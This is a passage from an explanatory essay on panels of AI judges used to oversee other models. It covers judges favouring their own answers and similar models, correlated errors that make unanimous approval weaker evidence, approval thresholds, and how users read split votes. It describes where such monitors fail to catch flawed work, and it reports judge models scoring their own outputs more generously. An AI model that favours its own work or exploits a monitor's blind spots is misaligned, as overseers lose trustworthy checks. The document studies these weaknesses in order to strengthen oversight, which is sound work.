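| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost less than a seventh as much. But most of its lead came from having better judges. On Natural Questions, it beat GPT-4 by 0.136 but beat Haiku, its best member, by only 0.014. On HotpotQA, Haiku alone did better than the panel. GPT-4's score on Natural Questions also rose to 0.725 with an instruction not to overthink. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had been relying on its background knowledge instead of comparing each answer with the reference.

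The panel's scores were also less biased. On one dataset, every judge model scored itself more generously than any other judge scored it. Pooling the votes dilutes one judge's preference for its own answers, but not a preference that all the judges share. The judges had a reference answer, which made their task easier than most oversight.

### Judges and the models they resemble

Using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the problem if the two models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity with

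(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks its answer at random, using the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models that have the same accuracies as the original pair and whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. The measure is 0 for models that agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 for models that always agree.

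In an earlier example, two models each got 20 of 100 four-option questions wrong. Both were wrong on 10 questions, and on 6 of those they gave the same wrong answer. They therefore agreed on 70 right answers and 6 wrong ones, or 76 per cent of the time. The expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3 per cent, so their similarity is 0.31. The correlation of their error vectors is higher, at 0.375, because it counts any two wrong answers as a match.

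Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions. The judges had no reference answers. They gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects ability, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After adjusting for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model had scored 51 per cent and the Qwen model 41 per cent.

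A judge can give similar models higher scores without favouring them, because it makes some of the same mistakes. Suppose one of the two models in the example judges the other and accepts only answers that match its own. It accepts 76 of the 100 answers, including 6 wrong ones. It would accept about 65 from an equally accurate but independent model.

Differences between models also matter when one trains another. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues had small models label data and trained larger models on those labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose by 7.4 points from 75.1 per cent, overtaking that of the small models that supervised them. Larger models that were less similar to their supervisor gained more. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy,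 so much of the raw relationship came from how good the supervisor was.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, AI judges will become less independent just as people find it harder to check AI systems themselves. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main cause of the trend. But the study shows only associations. Testing cause and effect would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

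### Evidence from newer judges

Kim and colleagues found a similar trend among more accurate models, but their finding is only partly independent support because one of their two question sets came from the Hugging Face leaderboard that Goel and colleagues also used.

*CyclicJudge* (2026), one of several later studies of judges' preferences, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores with the judges' average. On one benchmark, Claude scored its own answers 0.41 points above the average and every other model's answers below it. On another, it scored every model's answers, including its own, below the average. This comparison can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

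A judge may also rate its own family's answers highly because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues showing that simple comparisons can confuse quality with bias. It also cites a 2025 study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who adjusted for quality and still found that judges favoured their own family.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of judge, called a decision model, made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. This could be due to shared training, unclear scoring rules, or disagreement among the people whose ratings counted as correct, but the study couldn't separate these explanations.

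Enlarging the panel doesn't solve the problem. Kohli's nine judges were worth about two independent votes, and in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes on three language tasks. Changing the panel's members helped more. Replacing at most two judges on a panel of the five or seven most accurate made its errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy and their replacements ranked 15th or lower, but the removed judges had largely duplicated one another. The gain was small, so changing the members didn't make up for most of the shared errors.

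Some shared errors come from how a team presents the question. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) asked judges to compare two answers and then swapped their order. The smallest model changed its verdict 32 per cent of the time, and even one of the strongest did so 14.7 per cent of the time. If every judge sees the same answer first, this bias can push all their votes the same way. Varying the order between judges makes their errors more likely to cancel.

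### How many approvals should a team require?

Under a k-of-n rule, a panel of n judges accepts something if at least k of them approve it. Majority rule and unanimity are both rules of this kind. Suppose five independent judges each approve 80 per cent of sound functions and 20 per cent of flawed ones. Out of 1,000 functions, 100 are flawed, and rejecting a sound function costs 1 unit. The last three columns give the total cost if accepting a flawed function costs 1, 9 or 90 units:

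| Approvals required | Sound functions rejected | Flawed functions accepted | Total cost, 1 unit | Total cost, 9 units | Total cost, 90 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.1% | 67.2% | 68 | 605 | 6,051 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 26.3% | 32 | 242 | 2,371 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 58 | 104 | 573 |
| 4 | 26.3% | 0.7% | 237 | 242 | 297 |
| 5 | 67.2% | below 0.1% | 605 | 605 | 608 |

The best requirement is two approvals if the mistakes are equally bad, three if accepting a flawed function counts as a loss of 9 units, and four if it counts as a loss of 90. Even at 90 units, requiring unanimity is too strict, because it rejects two thirds of the sound functions.

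Raising the requirement from three approvals to four changes the decision only for functions with exactly three approvals, which are about 184 sound functions and 5 flawed ones. Rejecting the sound ones loses 184 units. Rejecting the flawed ones prevents a loss of about 46 units if each would lose 9, which is too little to justify the change, but about 461 units if each would lose 90, which is enough.

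The best threshold depends on the odds that a function is flawed multiplied by the relative harm of accepting it. Li and Hai call this product κ, and its values in the table are 1/9, 1 and 10. They prove that the best threshold never falls as κ rises, whether or not the judges' errors are correlated.

Correlation weakens the protection of a strict rule. Unanimity keeps flawed functions out because a single judge that detects the flaw can block them. If all five judges were copies that always agreed, every rule in the table would accept 20 per cent of the flawed functions and reject 20 per cent of the sound ones.

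### Thresholds for real panels

Li and Hai tested this on 28 models and four tasks, in which each model had to answer "approve" or "reject":

- 400 claims, each with a piece of evidence that supported or refuted it.
- 400 solutions to mathematics problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic error.
- 357 short programs, 157 of them altered so that they failed a test.
- 400 answers to questions that invite a common misconception.

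Twenty of the models were openly available and had up to 35 billion parameters. The other eight included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with their reasoning turned off. Each model judged every item four times, once with no randomness in its output and three times with some, which gave 174,384 votes.

The latent correlation between openly available models from different families averaged 0.58 on items the panel should accept and 0.60 on items it should reject. For repeated samples from one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. These models nearly always gave the same one-word verdict, so a majority of three samples was hardly better than a single sample. Samples can still be independent on a fixed question, because the correlation is measured across questions.

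Choosing models from different families made no clear difference. After Li and Hai adjusted for task and ability, the correlation on items the panel should reject was 0.06 lower for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, but the uncertainty range included zero.

For the eight models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the correlation on items the panel should reject was 0.90 for claims and 0.78 for misconceptions. This fits Goel and colleagues' trend, but the first figure is based on three pairs of models and the second on ten, because Li and Hai couldn't estimate the correlation when a judge approved or rejected almost everything. Letting these eight models reason first didn't clearly change the correlations, but reasoning seemed to make the openly available models less alike on claims and misconceptions.

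Li and Hai then used half of the items to choose a threshold for each panel and the other half to test it. They measured loss as the share of good items rejected plus κ times the share of bad items accepted, with values of κ from 0.25 to 4:

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| By cost, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| By cost, allowing for correlated errors | 50.77 |

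The last method reduced loss by 15.7 per cent compared with requiring a majority. About four fifths of that reduction came from taking costs into account, and the rest from allowing for correlation. Even so, allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41 per cent of cases. For panels made up of samples from one model, the total reduction was only 2 per cent, because the number of approvals required hardly matters when the members nearly always agree.

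Increasing the number of judges from 3 to 25 reduced average loss from 0.53 to 0.46 on programs but raised it from 0.90 to 0.92 on mathematics, where many of the small models serving as judges were close to guessing.

These results are useful to a team that has a few hundred past cases with known answers and can roughly estimate how serious each mistake would be. They are less informative about judges that share faults with the system they oversee, because the errors in the bad programs and mathematics solutions were planted. An AI author's own errors may be harder for similar judges to notice, as in the example at the start of this section.

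### When unanimity is weak evidence

If judges are independent and better than chance, each further approval makes it more likely that a function is sound. This pattern can fail if there is even a small chance that something has affected all the judges. Sasahara and colleagues cite *Too good to be true* (Gunn and colleagues, 2016) on this "paradox of unanimity".

Suppose half of all functions are sound, and each judge approves 80 per cent of sound functions and 20 per cent of flawed ones. There is also a 1 per cent chance that a fault, such as a broken prompt, makes every judge approve whatever it sees. If all n judges approve, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the function is sound as

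(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2ⁿ).

| Judges, all of whom approve | Chance the function is sound, no shared fault possible | Chance the function is sound, 1% risk of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 92.1% |
| 20 | above 99.9% | 68.2% |

Unanimous approval by 20 judges is weaker evidence here than unanimous approval by three. Twenty working judges would all approve a sound function only about 1 per cent of the time, so if all 20 approve, a shared fault is the more likely explanation. A vote of 16 to 4 would be far more convincing because it rules out the shared fault, and a 12-vote margin among independent judges leaves almost no doubt that the function is sound.

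The effect is much weaker if the judges are very accurate. If each approved 98 per cent of sound functions and 2 per cent of flawed ones, 20 working judges would all approve a sound function about two thirds of the time. A unanimously approved function would then be 98.5 per cent likely to be sound.

The shared influence doesn't have to be a malfunction. In an example from Li and Hai, nine judges each approve 75 per cent of good items and 25 per cent of bad ones, but their errors are more correlated on the bad items. Nine approvals are then weaker evidence of quality than eight, because a bad item that one judge approves tends to be approved by all of them. If the correlation were the same for good and bad items, more approvals would always be stronger evidence. Li and Hai measured almost equal average correlations for the two, at 0.58 and 0.60, so this reversal may be uncommon, although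 the correlations did differ for some pairs of models.

Shared errors can make unanimous mistakes far more common, though still infrequent. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70 per cent of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. That rose to about one in 2,000 with a latent correlation of 0.2, and about one in 66 with a correlation of 0.5.

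If a team asks a person to review only split votes, that person never sees the cases that every judge got wrong. Checking a random sample of unanimous approvals as well would help, if the person can recognise a flaw. If 2 per cent of those approvals were wrong, a sample of 150 would contain at least one mistake about 95 per cent of the time.

### Why good panels often look divided

A user may also worry too much about disagreement. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often a panel of independent, equally competent advisers splits, with at least two votes on each side. For K advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, this probability is

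1 − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p) − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q).

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one adviser is wrong and that at most one is right. Both approach zero as the panel grows, so a large panel almost always splits, even though its majority is almost always right.

Whether splits or correct majorities become near-certain faster depends on whether each adviser is right more than four fifths of the time. The probability of a nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly like pᴷ, and the probability of a wrong majority roughly like (2√(pq))ᴷ. The two rates are equal when p = 2√(pq), which means p = 4q, or p = 0.8. Below that, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority:

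| Accuracy of each adviser | Smallest panel in which a split is at least as likely as a correct majority |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 32 |
| 0.80 or more | none |

With 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 per cent of the time (counting half of the ties) and the panel splits 95.3 per cent of the time, so the two usually happen together. Sasahara and colleagues propose the boundary at four fifths as a guide to which panel sizes to test on users. It isn't a reason to stop adding advisers, since the majority keeps getting more accurate, and it isn't known to be the point at which people lose trust.

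In the same panel of 14, however, an 8–6 majority is right only 84.5 per cent of the time. Users therefore have good reason to trust a narrow majority less than a wide one.

The formula also gives a rough check for shared errors. In the simulations, a latent correlation of 0.5 reduced the share of questions on which the 14 advisers split from 95 to 63 per cent. If a panel splits much less often than independent advisers would, its members may therefore be making the same mistakes. Easy questions can also make splits less common, so a team must allow for difficulty. Correlation can also make splits more common. Sasahara and colleagues give an example in which four positively correlated advisers split 40 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent if they were independent.

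### How people use several AI advisers

In *More isn't always better* (2026), Tsuchiya and Baba studied people who received advice from several AI systems. According to Sasahara and colleagues, a single dissenting adviser made people less likely to conform to the majority, while wider disagreement confused them.

Whether less conformity is good depends on why the adviser dissents. If five independent advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time, a lone dissenter is wrong 64 times for every time it is right, so people should usually ignore it. But if the other four are near-copies of each other and share a blind spot, the dissenter may be the only one to have noticed the problem. The user can't tell from the 4–1 vote alone which case applies.

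People are not good at accounting for correlation between verdicts on their own. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026), in which both individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. A user who sees nine matching verdicts is therefore likely to count them as nine separate pieces of evidence, even if they carry only about as much information as two independent verdicts.

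One alternative is to show how often a given vote has been right in the past. If 1,000 earlier functions received unanimous approval and 40 of them proved to be flawed, the team can report that 96 per cent of unanimously approved functions were sound. That figure already includes the effect of shared errors, so the user doesn't have to estimate it. It applies only while the judges and the mix of functions stay much the same, and the team still needs a way to find out which earlier functions were flawed.

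Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing three displays: every adviser's verdict, the verdicts together with the vote margin and an estimate of confidence, and a single combined answer with the full panel available on request. They would measure how accurate users' decisions are, whether users trust the panel as much as the vote warrants, and how much effort users spend reconciling the verdicts. They haven't yet run these tests. They recommend that any display keep a minority's warning visible if it points to a serious risk. In code review, for example, a user who sees only "approved, 8 to 1" can't tell whether the dissenting judge objected to a variable name or found a flaw that exposes the password file.
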